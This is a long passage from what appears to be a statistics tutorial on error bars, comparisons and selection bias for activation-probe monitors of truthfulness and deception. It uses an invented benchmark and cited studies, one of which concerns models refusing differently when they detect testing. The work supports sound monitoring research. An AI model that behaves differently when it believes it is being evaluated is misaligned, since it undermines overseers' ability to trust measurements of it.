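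The evidence for the version with random splits is better than the theory suggests. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested each method on up to 500 fresh datasets per setting and used 100,000 further rows to find the true error, which avoids the problem with Roth's results. They found excellent average coverage with 90/10 splits and recommend at least 25 such splits for datasets of more than about 100 rows. However, all their rows were independent. They also left three regression datasets with extreme outliers or highly correlated features out of the main comparison because every method did badly on them.

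### Methods that split the data in half

Dietterich's *5×2 cross-validation*, from 1998, repeats 2-fold cross-validation five times. Each time, the researcher splits the data in half, trains a probe on each half and tests it on the other. If d is the difference between the two accuracies in one repetition, then

SE² = (1/10) × Σ d²,

with the sum running over the five repetitions. The margin is 2.57 standard errors, from the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. The accuracy in the middle of the interval comes from only the first of the ten tests.

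Dietterich designed the method to compare two learning algorithms, and it is a poor choice for measuring the performance of a single one. The invented probes would train on 60 questions instead of 108, and the margin would still be about 9 points. In the tests by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, coverage for most learners settled near 95% only with 5,000 rows or more. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, coverage started at 90% and fell as datasets grew, because training on half the data understated how well a model trained on the full dataset would perform.

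Nadeau and Bengio's *conservative Z* method uses halves in a better way. (Roth gives the same name to the undivided standard deviation, which is a different method.) The researcher splits the questions into two halves and, within each half, averages the accuracy over several random splits into training and test questions. The two averages have no data in common, so the difference between them shows how much a result varies between independent datasets. After R such halvings,

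SE² = (1/2R) × Σ (difference between the halves)².

The centre of the interval comes from random splits of the full dataset. The standard error is usually too large, since it describes results from half as many questions. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of questions, the standard error would be at least 4.5 points for the invented benchmark, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found coverage slightly above 95% with ten or more halvings. For small datasets they recommend 25 halvings with ten splits each, which takes 510 training runs.

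### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues estimate the error of cross-validation by running it on part of the data and comparing the result with a test on the rest. For the invented benchmark, the steps are:

1. Shuffle the 120 questions into ten folds of 12 and set one fold aside.
2. Run 9-fold cross-validation on the other 108 questions and record the average accuracy, A.
3. Train one probe on all 108 questions and record its accuracy, B, on the 12 set aside.
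4. Calculate a = (A − B)², and b = the variance of the 12 question scores divided by 12.
5. Do this for each of the ten folds, then reshuffle and repeat many times.
6. Subtract the average b from the average a.

A and B differ because A is an imperfect estimate of the probe's true accuracy and because B, which comes from only 12 questions, is imprecise. The average b measures the imprecision of B, so subtracting it leaves the mean squared error of A. The impossibility theorem does not rule out this estimate, because the estimate uses more than the errors from one run of cross-validation.

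The result is an unbiased estimate for 9-fold cross-validation on 108 questions. The researcher multiplies it by 9/10 to adjust for the full 120 and takes the square root. Bates and colleagues then limit this standard error to between the usual one (2.4 points here) and √10 times that (7.7 points), because the subtraction can produce implausible or negative values. They also correct the centre of the interval for the smaller training sets in the inner loop. The interval is meant to contain the accuracy of the probe trained on all the data, so for the invented benchmark its margin should be closer to 8.8 points than 6.3.

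In their simulations of logistic regression, nominal 90% intervals should have missed the error of the model trained on the full dataset 10% of the time. The three methods below missed it this often:

| Observations and features | Usual interval | Nested | 80/20 split, then retraining on everything | Nested width relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20, weak signal | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.2 |
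| 100 and 20, stronger signal | 14% | 5% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 200 and 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 13% | 1.7 |
| 90 and 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 16% | 1.5 |
| 90 and 1,000, correlated features | 30% | 13% | 19% | 1.8 |

Nested cross-validation removed most of the excess misses but not all of them in the two smallest, widest datasets, which most resemble a probe study.

Its main drawback is computing time. Ten folds and 200 repetitions, as in these simulations, require 20,000 training runs. That is impractical for large neural networks, but a linear probe on saved activations may train in a tenth of a second, so 20,000 runs would take about half an hour. For datasets of up to about 100 rows, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend five folds and at least 25 repetitions, which require at least 625 runs. With only three repetitions, the method did notably worse on complex learners, and the limits on implausible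 values determined almost all of the standard errors for a neural network.

### Intervals for the probes already trained

In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) instead asked what quantity the simple interval is valid for. Their target is the average true accuracy of the k probes trained during cross-validation. For a yes-or-no outcome with one row per question, their standard error is the ordinary binomial one. With several rows per question, the equivalent is the standard error calculated from the question scores, so the interval for the invented benchmark would be 85% ± 4.7 points.

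The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it concerns a narrower target, the average true accuracy of the ten probes already trained. If an unlucky sample of questions made all ten worse, this average would fall too, and the interval would only have to contain the lower value, not the average over other training sets. The developers will discard these ten probes and train an eleventh, so a safety claim is rarely about this target. The interval's width can still serve as a minimum, since an error bar for the final probe will normally be at least as wide.

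Bayle and colleagues tested it on datasets of 700 to 11,000 rows, using logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. Coverage was near 95% even with 700 rows, and the intervals were the narrowest of those compared. They deliberately kept most of the learners stable by using strong penalties or shallow trees. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues checked how often the same intervals contained the error of a model trained on the full dataset. Coverage was generally good but somewhat too low, and it worsened on large datasets for learners that kept improving with more data.

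### When a probe is stable enough

The validity of this interval depends on how stable the training procedure is. One condition that Bayle and colleagues use is that, when a single training example is replaced, the mean squared change in the loss on a test example shrinks faster than 1/n as the dataset size n grows.

Their formula gives a rough check for the invented benchmark. If replacing one training question changes the probe's answer on an average of one test row in 480, the possible departure from their theory is already as large as the variance the interval measures, and the guarantee is useless. A probe with 4,096 weights and 108 training questions could easily be this sensitive. But the guarantee is for the worst case, and the interval may work without it. When Bayle and colleagues deliberately made a neural network and a random forest less stable, the intervals for a single model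 stayed accurate, because the instability was still small compared with the ordinary variation between test examples.

Penalizing large weights is the simplest way to stabilize a probe. Without a penalty, logistic regression on 432 rows and 4,096 features has no unique solution, because it can separate the training labels perfectly and then keep lowering its loss by enlarging the weights. With a penalty of fixed strength per row, one training example can change the weights by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. The penalty stabilizes accuracy less than it stabilizes smoother measures, because a tiny change in a row's score can move the row across the threshold.

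Scikit-learn's default settings fix the total penalty, but the total loss grows with the number of rows, so adding rows makes the penalty relatively weaker. A stronger penalty may lower the probe's accuracy.

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues ran one experiment on data with as many features as a probe has. It used 500 rows, between 100 and 6,400 features, and a linear model that sets many weights to zero. The Nadeau–Bengio correction, conservative Z and nested cross-validation all performed very well. This is encouraging, but 500 independent rows contain much more information than 120 questions, and results were less favourable in the simulations with 90 observations.

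### Cross-validated AUROC

LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan published a standard error for cross-validated AUROC in 2015. It resembles DeLong's method, but compares rows only within their own fold. For each positive row, the researcher calculates the share of negatives in the same fold that it outscores, subtracts the fold's AUROC, and divides by the total number of positives. For each negative row, the researcher does the same with the share of positives in the fold that outscore it, but divides by the total number of negatives. The squared standard error is the sum of the squares of these values. If a question has several rows, the researcher adds their values together before squaring the total.

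The calculation needs only the ten probes from the original run. According to Bayle and colleagues, its proof requires a limited number of folds and a probe whose performance converges to that of one fixed rule as the data grows. Like DeLong's formula, it leaves out the variance from training, so it is most trustworthy when the signal is strong and there are many questions.

Nested cross-validation in its published form works only for measures that average over rows, so it doesn't apply to AUROC. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that conservative Z and the Nadeau–Bengio correction could in principle be used instead, because they need only one number from each split, but they did not test this. Roth tested the Nadeau–Bengio correction on AUROC, using folds, and found 76% coverage on a measure where a perfect interval would score about 83%.

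### Keeping questions together at every level

In all of these methods, the units to split are the 120 questions, and n in every formula is a number of questions. Grouping the outer split by question is not enough if a later step shuffles individual rows.

In nested cross-validation, splitting rows from the same question across inner folds leaks information, which biases A but not B. The squared gap between them then includes this bias, so the interval is too wide and may have the wrong centre. In conservative Z, shuffling rows makes the standard error too small, because both halves contain rows from the same questions and their results agree too closely.

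If the researcher retrains the probe on each bootstrap resample, ordinary cross-validation can put one copy of a repeated question in the training set and another in the test set. Roth reran 5-fold cross-validation on 500 bootstrap samples of each dataset, and the resulting intervals had 67% coverage for logistic regression but only 22% for decision trees. Roth attributes the low coverage for trees to their instability. Leaked copies are another likely cause, since duplicated rows inflated decision trees' scores more than any other learner's in Roth's experiments. Keeping all copies of a question in the same fold prevents the leak.

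### Testing whether a probe beats chance

A *permutation test* avoids the variance problem by answering a narrower question, namely whether the probe has learned anything about the labels at all. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire cross-validation, including any choice of settings, and records the accuracy. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that did at least as well)/(1 + 1,000).

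Every shuffled run has the same overlapping training sets as the real one, so the comparison accounts for the overlap without anyone having to estimate it.

The shuffling must match the structure of the data. In the invented benchmark, the researcher should shuffle the four labels within each question, so that each question keeps two true and two false options. If all the rows of a question shared one label, the researcher would instead swap labels between whole questions.

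For a probe that labels two options of every question as true, shuffled labels would give accuracies around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The observed 85% is more than 13 standard deviations higher, so the test would return its smallest possible p-value, about 0.001, as it would for an accuracy of 70%. The test is useful for a weak result such as 55%, where it is unclear whether there is any signal, but it cannot show that a monitor is accurate enough to use. A probe that responds only to answer length would also pass if true answers tended to be longer.

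### Setting questions aside

The alternative to cross-validation is to keep some questions out of training and test one frozen probe on them. The clustered standard error is then valid without any assumption about stability. With only 120 questions, this gives a wide interval, a less well-trained probe, or both. The table is based on the same assumed variation between questions as before.

| Training questions | Test questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
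|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 12 | 7.6 points | 15.0 points |
| 96 | 24 | 5.4 points | 10.6 points |
| 80 | 40 | 4.2 points | 8.2 points |
| 60 | 60 | 3.4 points | 6.7 points |

Cross-validation gives a margin of 6.3 points for the training procedure, which is smaller than the margin from any split in the table. The margins are closer for a claim about one probe. The final probe's margin was 8.8 points, while setting aside 40 questions gives 8.2 but leaves a third fewer questions for training.

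Bates and colleagues warn against testing on part of the data and then retraining on all of it, because the interval applies to the model that was tested. For the developers' probe, that would mean testing on 24 questions and retraining on all 120 before deployment. In the simulations above, 90% intervals used this way missed the retrained model's error 13% to 20% of the time, even though they were more than twice as wide as the usual cross-validation intervals.

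Writing new questions is better than either option. If the developers train the final probe on all 120 questions and freeze it, about 35 new questions would give the same 8.8-point margin as cross-validation, and 68 would reduce it to 6.3 points. The new questions have to be of the same kind as the originals and stay unused until the probe is final.

### Which method to use

The numbers of training runs below are for one probe design with fixed settings, and every split keeps questions whole.

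| Situation | Method | Training runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is about one probe, and new questions are available | Freeze the probe and use a clustered standard error on the new questions | 1 | Changing the probe in response to the results requires another set of questions |
| The claim is about the final probe, with no new questions | Nested cross-validation with at least 25 repetitions | 625 or more | Can still be too narrow with very few questions |
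| The claim is about the training procedure, with around 100 questions | Nested cross-validation or conservative Z | 510 or more | Often wider than necessary |
| The claim is about the training procedure, with several hundred questions | Nadeau–Bengio with at least 25 random 90/10 splits | 25 | Makes no separate allowance for differences between trained probes |
| The result is an AUROC | Conservative Z, with LeDell's standard error as a check | 510 | Little direct evidence on coverage |
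| Only one finished 10-fold run is available | Standard error from question scores, multiplied by 1.45 | None | A rule of thumb |
| The result is close to chance | Permutation test, alongside an interval | 10,000 | Doesn't measure how accurate the probe is |

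## Comparing monitors and choosing layers or thresholds on the same data

Papers about a new monitor usually compare it with an alternative, such as an older probe or a prompted language model. This comparison needs an error bar for the difference between the two scores, rather than one for each score. Researchers also often try many versions of the monitor before settling on one. If they pick the version that did best on the test questions, its score will be too high on average, and an error bar for that score doesn't account for this.

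### Why overlapping error bars do not settle a comparison

Suppose researchers test two frozen monitors, A and B, on the same 120 questions, and each monitor gives one verdict per question. A is right on 102 questions (85%) and B on 93 (77.5%). The usual 95% intervals are 78.6% to 91.4% for A and 70.0% to 85.0% for B. These overlap by more than six points, but the difference could still be significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists inferring non-significance from overlap among the common misreadings of confidence intervals.

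When two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. But the converse is false, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on health surveys, points out. The intervals for A and B would separate only if the gap were 13.9 points, the sum of their margins. That standard is too strict, because A's score is unlikely to be far too high while B's is far too low. For independent results, the standard error of the difference is

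SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

which is 5.0 points here, so a gap of 9.8 points would be enough. In simulations of independent samples, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking 84% intervals for overlap came closest to a test at the 5% level.

Error bars of one standard error mislead in the opposite direction. Two such bars of equal length stop overlapping when the p-value is about 0.16, so a visible gap between them is weak evidence of a difference.

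### Taking differences question by question

The figure of 5.0 points would be right if A and B had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, so some of the luck cancels out. A set of unusually hard questions lowers both scores, so it has less effect on the gap between them.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 88 | 14 |
| A wrong | 5 | 13 |

To use this, the researcher gives each question a difference d, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is (14 − 5)/120, or 7.5 points. Its squared standard error is

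SE² = Var(d)/n = (19/120 − 0.075²)/120,

so the standard error is 3.6 points. The paired interval is 7.5 ± 7.0 points, while the unpaired one is 7.5 ± 9.8.

Miller recommends paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions. His equivalent formula subtracts 2r × SE_A × SE_B from the unpaired variance, where r is the correlation between the two sets of question scores. In this example r is 0.5, which halves the variance. A reader who knows only the two accuracies can't calculate r, so Miller encourages authors to publish it along with the difference and its standard error.

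If each question has several rows, the differences also need a clustered standard error. The formula is the same as for a single score,

SE² = (1/n²) Σ D²,

except that D is now the total, within a question, of each row's difference minus the average difference. Suppose a second probe labels 384 of the 480 rows in the invented truthfulness benchmark correctly, five points fewer than the original probe. The original probe gets two more rows right on 12 questions, one more on 18, one fewer on 10 and two fewer on 4. The standard error of the difference is then 1.9 points. Treating the rows as independent could give as little as 1.6.

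Comparing two training procedures by cross-validation is harder than comparing two frozen monitors. The documentation for a nested cross-validation package from tidymodels, a family of statistical software for R, cites a proof that the difference between two stable procedures can itself be unstable. The documentation advises treating a gap between two cross-validation estimates as a reason to investigate further rather than as a finding.

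### When the verdict depends on the test

*McNemar's test* uses only the 19 questions on which A and B disagree. If the monitors were equally accurate, each would have an even chance of winning any disagreement, and the chance of B winning five or fewer of the 19 would be 3.2%. Doubling this to allow for a lopsided result in either direction gives an exact p-value of 0.064. The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed result, which gives 0.041.

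The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level by one version of the test but not the other. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour the mid-p version and consider the exact test too conservative. Arawjo found the same pattern in simulations of small benchmarks, where tests that should have given 5% false positives gave 1.0% on average with the exact version and 1.9% with mid-p. The mid-p version detected 33% of the real differences, compared with 28% for the exact version.

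Mid-p seems the better choice, as long as the researchers choose it before seeing the p-values. But if A had missed one of the 14 questions that it alone got right, the mid-p value would have been 0.064. Researchers shouldn't report such a fragile result only as significant or not significant. They can say that A was 7.5 points more accurate and give an interval for the difference.

The *Bonett–Price interval* is a paired interval adjusted for small samples. It adds one question to each kind of disagreement and two to the total, so

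a = (14 + 1)/(120 + 2) and b = (5 + 1)/(120 + 2),

and the interval is

a − b ± 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/(120 + 2)).

This gives 0.1 to 14.6 points, so A could be barely better than B or much better.

Bowyer and colleagues proposed a Bayesian alternative that works like their method for grouped questions, but with prior distributions for the two accuracies and the correlation between them. In their simulations of small paired benchmarks, only the Bayesian methods came close to their stated coverage. Arawjo later compared this method with Bonett–Price on 15 to 100 examples, including cases where nearly all disagreements favoured one model. The 95% intervals had almost the same average coverage (97.9% for Bonett–Price and 97.4% for the Bayesian method). In the worst case, coverage was 91.7% for Bonett–Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian method.

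Each worst case comes from only 300 simulated datasets, so that gap could be partly chance. The Bayesian method also detected slightly more real differences (24% compared with 20%). Bonett–Price is still a sensible default because it is simple and needs no prior. The paired bootstrap is a poor substitute because its coverage averaged 78% and was below 90% even with 100 examples.

### Why the best layer looks too good

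So far, both monitors were fixed before the test. If the researchers instead chose A as the best of 32 probes, one for each layer of a language model, using the same 120 questions, then its lead over B is partly luck.

In the invented truthfulness benchmark, suppose the probe on each of the 32 layers has a true accuracy of 80%. The measured accuracies will differ by chance, and if their errors are independent, the highest will be 2.07 standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 2.42 points, this is 5.0 points, so the researchers would typically report 85%. The usual 95% interval around the highest score would contain the true accuracy only 44% of the time.

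Real layers aren't independent, because probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of layers has correlation ρ, the average luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It also shrinks if a few layers are much better than the others, since the rest have little chance of being chosen.

| Versions tried | Average luck of the best, independent | With correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
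| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 32 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 7.8 points | 3.5 points |

The number of versions grows quickly because choices multiply. Trying 32 layers with three ways of selecting tokens and five penalty strengths makes 480 versions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used a shorter search, which picked the five best layers with one standard design and then compared three kinds of linear probe and three ways of selecting tokens on those layers. Researchers who tune a probe this much need test data that they didn't use for tuning.

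One easily overlooked choice is the *direction* of the score, meaning whether a high value indicates a lie or an honest answer. If researchers choose it by looking at the test results, no probe can have an AUROC below 0.5. On the 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues discussed earlier, a useless probe would then average about 0.57. Choosing both the direction and the best of 32 independent layers this way would raise the average to about 0.70. Researchers should use the training data to choose the direction instead.

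Choosing a threshold on the test rows also inflates measured accuracy. A monitor that performs at chance, tested on 100 positives and 100 negatives, will average about 54% accuracy if researchers pick the threshold that works best on those rows. With 24 of each, it will average 58%. Even a threshold chosen on separate data leaves the true false-alarm rate uncertain. For prompted monitors, rewriting the prompt ten times and keeping the best result leaves as much room for luck as trying ten layers.

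### How tuning can find a signal in noise

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated gene-activity datasets with 40 samples and 6,000 features. They drew both classes from the same distribution, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. For each dataset they tried many settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error, and treated that error as the result.

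With one type of classifier, the reported error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. With another, which had two settings to tune, it was below 30% in 38% of them. The bias came from using the same test results both to pick the settings and to report performance, even though every run of cross-validation kept its training and test samples separate.

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that selection bias can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms. A tuned probe could therefore appear to beat an untuned baseline just because researchers tried more versions of it.

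The size of the bias depends on the data and the method. Tidymodels cites another experiment on pure noise, in which the tuned error was less than three points too low with 400 rows and 100 features. With 40 rows and 1,000 features, it was 11.6 points too low for one classifier, 2.5 for another and 0.2 for a decision tree. A probe study with 120 questions and thousands of activation values is more like the second case, because it also has far more features than rows.

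### Choosing inside the training folds

The solution is to treat the search as part of training and repeat it for every test fold. For the invented benchmark, the steps are:

1. Set aside one of the ten folds, with its 12 questions.
2. On the other 108 questions, run 5-fold cross-validation for each of the 32 layers, keeping questions whole.
3. Choose the layer with the best result, train a probe on it using all 108 questions, and fix its direction and threshold.
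4. Test this probe once on the 12 questions set aside.
5. Repeat for the other nine folds and average the results.

This procedure, also called nested cross-validation, removes the selection bias from the score. Bates and colleagues use the same name for a method that estimates an error bar. Varma and Simon found that this procedure gave estimates very close to the error on independent data.

The result applies to the whole procedure, including the search, so the chosen layer may differ between folds. *HalluTracer* (2026), a study of predicting whether a model's answer will be truthful, chose a layer separately in each of five training folds, and in one case the five choices included three different layers. Averaging the scores from all the layers worked better than using the chosen layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.55 to 5.15 AUROC points. Averaging can therefore improve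 a probe and remove the need to choose a layer.

Computing time is rarely an obstacle for linear probes. The procedure above trains 1,610 of them, which takes under three minutes at a tenth of a second each. Adding the error bars of Bates and colleagues would require at least 625 searches of about 160 training runs each, or about 100,000 runs in total, which would take nearly three hours.

The loss of data matters more. Each inner probe trains on about 86 questions instead of 108, and the search compares layers using only those 108, so it may choose a worse layer than a search on all 120 would. As with ordinary cross-validation, the score will usually be a little pessimistic, because the final probe trains on more data.

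Pessimism can also come from the imbalance, described earlier, that leaving out one sample creates in the training labels. According to tidymodels, nested cross-validation on Varma and Simon's noise gave an average error of 54.2% instead of 50%, which they attributed to training on 39 samples instead of 40. The imbalance is a more likely explanation, because a smaller training set can't reduce accuracy when there is nothing to learn.

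Selection sometimes changes results little. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used nested cross-validation to choose the number of dimensions for a probe of whether answers are correct. On one language model, the AUROC was 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 with a fixed number of dimensions. On another, it was 0.788 with nesting and 0.761 with the fixed number. The paper concludes that tuning did not inflate its results. However, it compared nesting with one fixed setting rather than the best of the ten it searched, and the search it describes did not include the choice of layer.

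Researchers with separate test sets can do the whole search on the training data. Bajwa and Poesio compared all 32 layers by cross-validation on training examples, using a very simple probe, and then tested their probes on other datasets. This keeps the search from biasing the test results and is the easiest solution when there is enough data.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers sometimes report a result for every layer, model or attack instead of choosing one. If they run 20 independent tests and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%.

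*Holm's method* keeps the chance of any false positive among m tests at 5% or less. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether language models follow stated scoring rules, used it for six tests, with limits ranging from 0.0083 to 0.05. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) also used it, for McNemar tests of whether models refuse the same prompts at different rates when a cue suggests that they are being tested.

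If the comparison of A and B were one of three and had the smallest p-value, its p-value of 0.041 would not be significant, because the threshold would be 0.017. *Simultaneous intervals* also adjust for multiple comparisons, by widening every interval so that all of them together have 95% coverage. For small benchmarks, Arawjo recommends the Šidák method, which gives each of m intervals a confidence level of 0.95^(1/m). With three comparisons, each interval has a confidence level of 98.3%, and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between A and B becomes −1.4 to 16.2 points.

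Holm's method can be too strict when the tests are closely related, as they are for neighbouring layers. The *Romano–Wolf method* estimates how closely related they are:

1. Resample whole questions, using the same resample for every comparison.
2. Calculate how far each difference moves from its original value, in standard errors, and record the largest movement.
3. Repeat thousands of times to find out how large the largest movement is by chance.
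4. Declare significant any observed difference that exceeds 95% of these values, then repeat the process with the remaining comparisons.

Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method for benchmarks with at least 30 examples, unless one of the models has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. In his simulations with yes-or-no results, it detected the best model's advantage over all the others 22.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Holm's method. This gain is small, and the simplicity of Holm's method may outweigh it.

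### What corrections change in probe studies

Several recent probe studies use a *max-statistic* correction, which is similar to Romano–Wolf without the final repetition. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applied one to 32 layers when studying how a language model represents demographic identity. In three analyses, the layer with the largest effect was too noisy to pass the correction, while a layer with a smaller, steadier effect passed. In one of these, effects of 0.0030 and 0.0026 failed and an effect of 0.0010 passed.

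A corrected test can also confirm that some layer works without supporting a broader claim. Yen found AUROCs as high as 0.94 and 0.98 in two tests of a probe for conflicts between a text and a model's memory. Both passed a max-statistic test. But Yen had decided in advance that a claim about most layers would require the probe to beat chance results on at least half of the 21 layers. Even before correction, it beat randomly chosen directions on no more than two layers, so he rejected the claim.

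The choice of statistical method can considerably change the number of significant results. Bhandari and Lingthep made 72 comparisons between probes for incorrect tool calls and simpler measures of a model's uncertainty. For their main test, they randomly swapped the two detectors' scores within whole tasks 10,000 times. After Holm correction, six differences were significant, all for one model under one kind of attack, whereas 22 of the 72 simultaneous bootstrap intervals excluded zero.

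They report both counts and attribute the gap to the different ways of estimating uncertainty. The swap test may have missed real differences. For example, it found no significant difference between AUROCs of 0.621 and 0.799 on 315 tool calls. Swapping puts scores from both detectors into one ranking, which adds noise if their scales differ. Converting each detector's scores to ranks before swapping would prevent this.

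Researchers also have to decide which tests belong together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped tests by the claim they support, with 16 main results in one family and 24 robustness checks in another. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) corrected for eight comparisons, seven of which remained significant, but discloses that the eight were chosen after the results were available. Holm's method can't account for comparisons that researchers examined but left out.

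A non-significant difference doesn't show that two monitors are equally good. To support that claim, researchers can decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls within that margin. Shkolnikov used a margin of 0.05 in either direction in his deception experiments. With a margin of five points, the interval of 0.1 to 14.6 points for the difference between A and B would not show that they were equivalent.

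### Fixing choices in advance

*Pre-registration* means publishing the planned tests, thresholds and success criteria before collecting or analysing the data. It prevents researchers from moving the threshold or redefining success after seeing the results. It can also mean fewer corrections are needed. *Excess Separability* (2026), which used probes to study whether models had seen benchmark questions in training, pre-registered a single summary score, so it didn't have to correct for testing many layers.

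A fixed standard still has to allow for sampling error. In the lie-detection study described earlier, the AUROC missed its preset minimum by much less than one standard error. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* allows for this error by applying preset limits to both the estimate and its interval. One effect of 0.068 was clearly large enough when judged by the estimate, but "in between" when judged by its interval of 0.012 to 0.122. Another effect, of 0.037, was clearly too small to matter by either rule, although its p-value was below 0.001.

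The main objection to fixing every choice in advance is that, in exploratory work, researchers often don't know which layer contains a signal, or what the signal looks like, until they have examined the data. A plan written too early may commit them to a poor test. This justifies exploring freely, but not reporting the result as if it came from a planned test. Researchers can explore on one set of questions, write down the layer, direction and threshold, and then test that exact probe on another set. If they have no further questions, they can label the result as exploratory. *Readable, Faithful, Used* similarly notes that most of the layers it highlights came from its search and that these findings need replication in a second model.

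*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models handle intermediate steps in arithmetic, labels each analysis as pre-registered, run with a decision rule written beforehand, exploratory, or pilot work. One pre-registered test found a gain of 6.4 points, short of the required 8.25, and the study reports the result as unclear.

Plans also change for practical reasons. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical information that language models leave out, includes a table comparing its plan with what happened. The plan called for a structured evaluation of every response in the main phase, but only 245 of 3,600 received one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* has an outside timestamp proving that its plan existed before grading, but discloses that the models had already produced some of the outputs when the plan was timestamped. Disclosures like these let readers judge which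 results could have influenced the plan.

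## Errors that the interval does not include

Suppose the developers of the invented truthfulness probe keep each question's rows together, use a suitable cross-validation method and report 85% ± 6.3 points. That interval applies to new questions written in the same way as the original 120. It doesn't cover the chance that the probe responds to wording rather than truth, that some labels are wrong, or that the probe fails on other kinds of text. Any of these could matter more than sampling error, and collecting more rows of the same kind would not fix them.

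### Cues in the wording

TruthfulQA is a widely used benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. The current version has 790 questions, each paired with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could tell the true answers from the false ones without seeing the questions. The classifier used six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are. In 5-fold cross-validation, with both answers to a question kept in the same fold, it labelled 68.9% of answers correctly. Its AUROC was 0.715, with an interval of 0.691 to 0.740.

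The most important difference between the true and false answers is negation. About 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false answers, because the right response to a misconception is often "no". The interval is valid for further questions of this kind, because they would probably have the same pattern, but it is not evidence that the classifier can recognise truth.

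Activations contain information about length and wording, so a probe trained on these answers can learn the same cues. Grouped cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because the cues are equally useful in every fold. Adding questions makes the score more precise without making it a better measure of truthfulness.

To see how much such cues matter, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on language models' internal representations of the TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs about similar misconceptions, in which the false answer had the wording typical of true ones. Five of the nine chose the true answer less than half the time. The worst, based on Llama-3.2-3B, was right 26.7% of the time (Wilson interval 20% to 35%), although it scored 63.4% on ordinary factual questions. Training it on 476 TruthfulQA pairs selected to weaken the cues raised its score on the new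 pairs to 45.0%, while training on 476 random pairs did not help. The test shows that several of the classifiers had learned wording as well as truth, although real data would rarely be this unfavourable, because a language model was instructed to write the new pairs this way.

The size of the problem varies widely between benchmarks. The same six features gave an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, but only 0.509 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

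### Reporting a surface baseline

A researcher can measure how far wording alone would go by training a text classifier on the same rows, with the same labels and folds as the probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the resulting score the *floor* and calculates how much of the remaining room the probe gains:

share gained = (probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

If a text classifier labelled 336 rows of the invented benchmark correctly (70%), the probe's 85% would be halfway between that baseline and a perfect score. The paper should report both accuracies and a paired, clustered interval for the 15-point difference.

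Garg applied this check to published probes, using short sequences of letters and words as the text features. The floor was near chance on most of the true-or-false datasets he examined, but it was 97% and 99% on two datasets of number comparisons, so a high probe score on either of those two means little. Text classifiers also reached 92% to 98% when predicting users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from role-played conversations, about the same as the published probes.

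The floor depends on the text classifier, and a better one could raise it. A baseline can also be too capable, though. Namjoo and colleagues cite a language model that reached 83% on TruthfulQA after training on the answers alone, but such a model may contain information about which answers are true. Simple features can't, so they are easier to interpret. Even then, a probe that beats the floor may rely partly on wording, and one that only equals it may not rely on wording at all. Testing on pairs with matched or reversed wording gives more direct evidence of whether a probe relies on wording.

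### When a language model supplies the labels

Researchers often use a language model as a *judge* to label more text than people could read. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label its test conversations, with subsets checked by hand. It also removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or gave an uncertain label. Removing them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the results apply only to clear cases.

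A judge's mistakes don't average out as the dataset grows. Suppose a model deceives users in a share θ of dialogues. If the judge flags a share q₁ of the deceptive dialogues and correctly passes a share q₀ of the honest ones, the share that it flags overall will average

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

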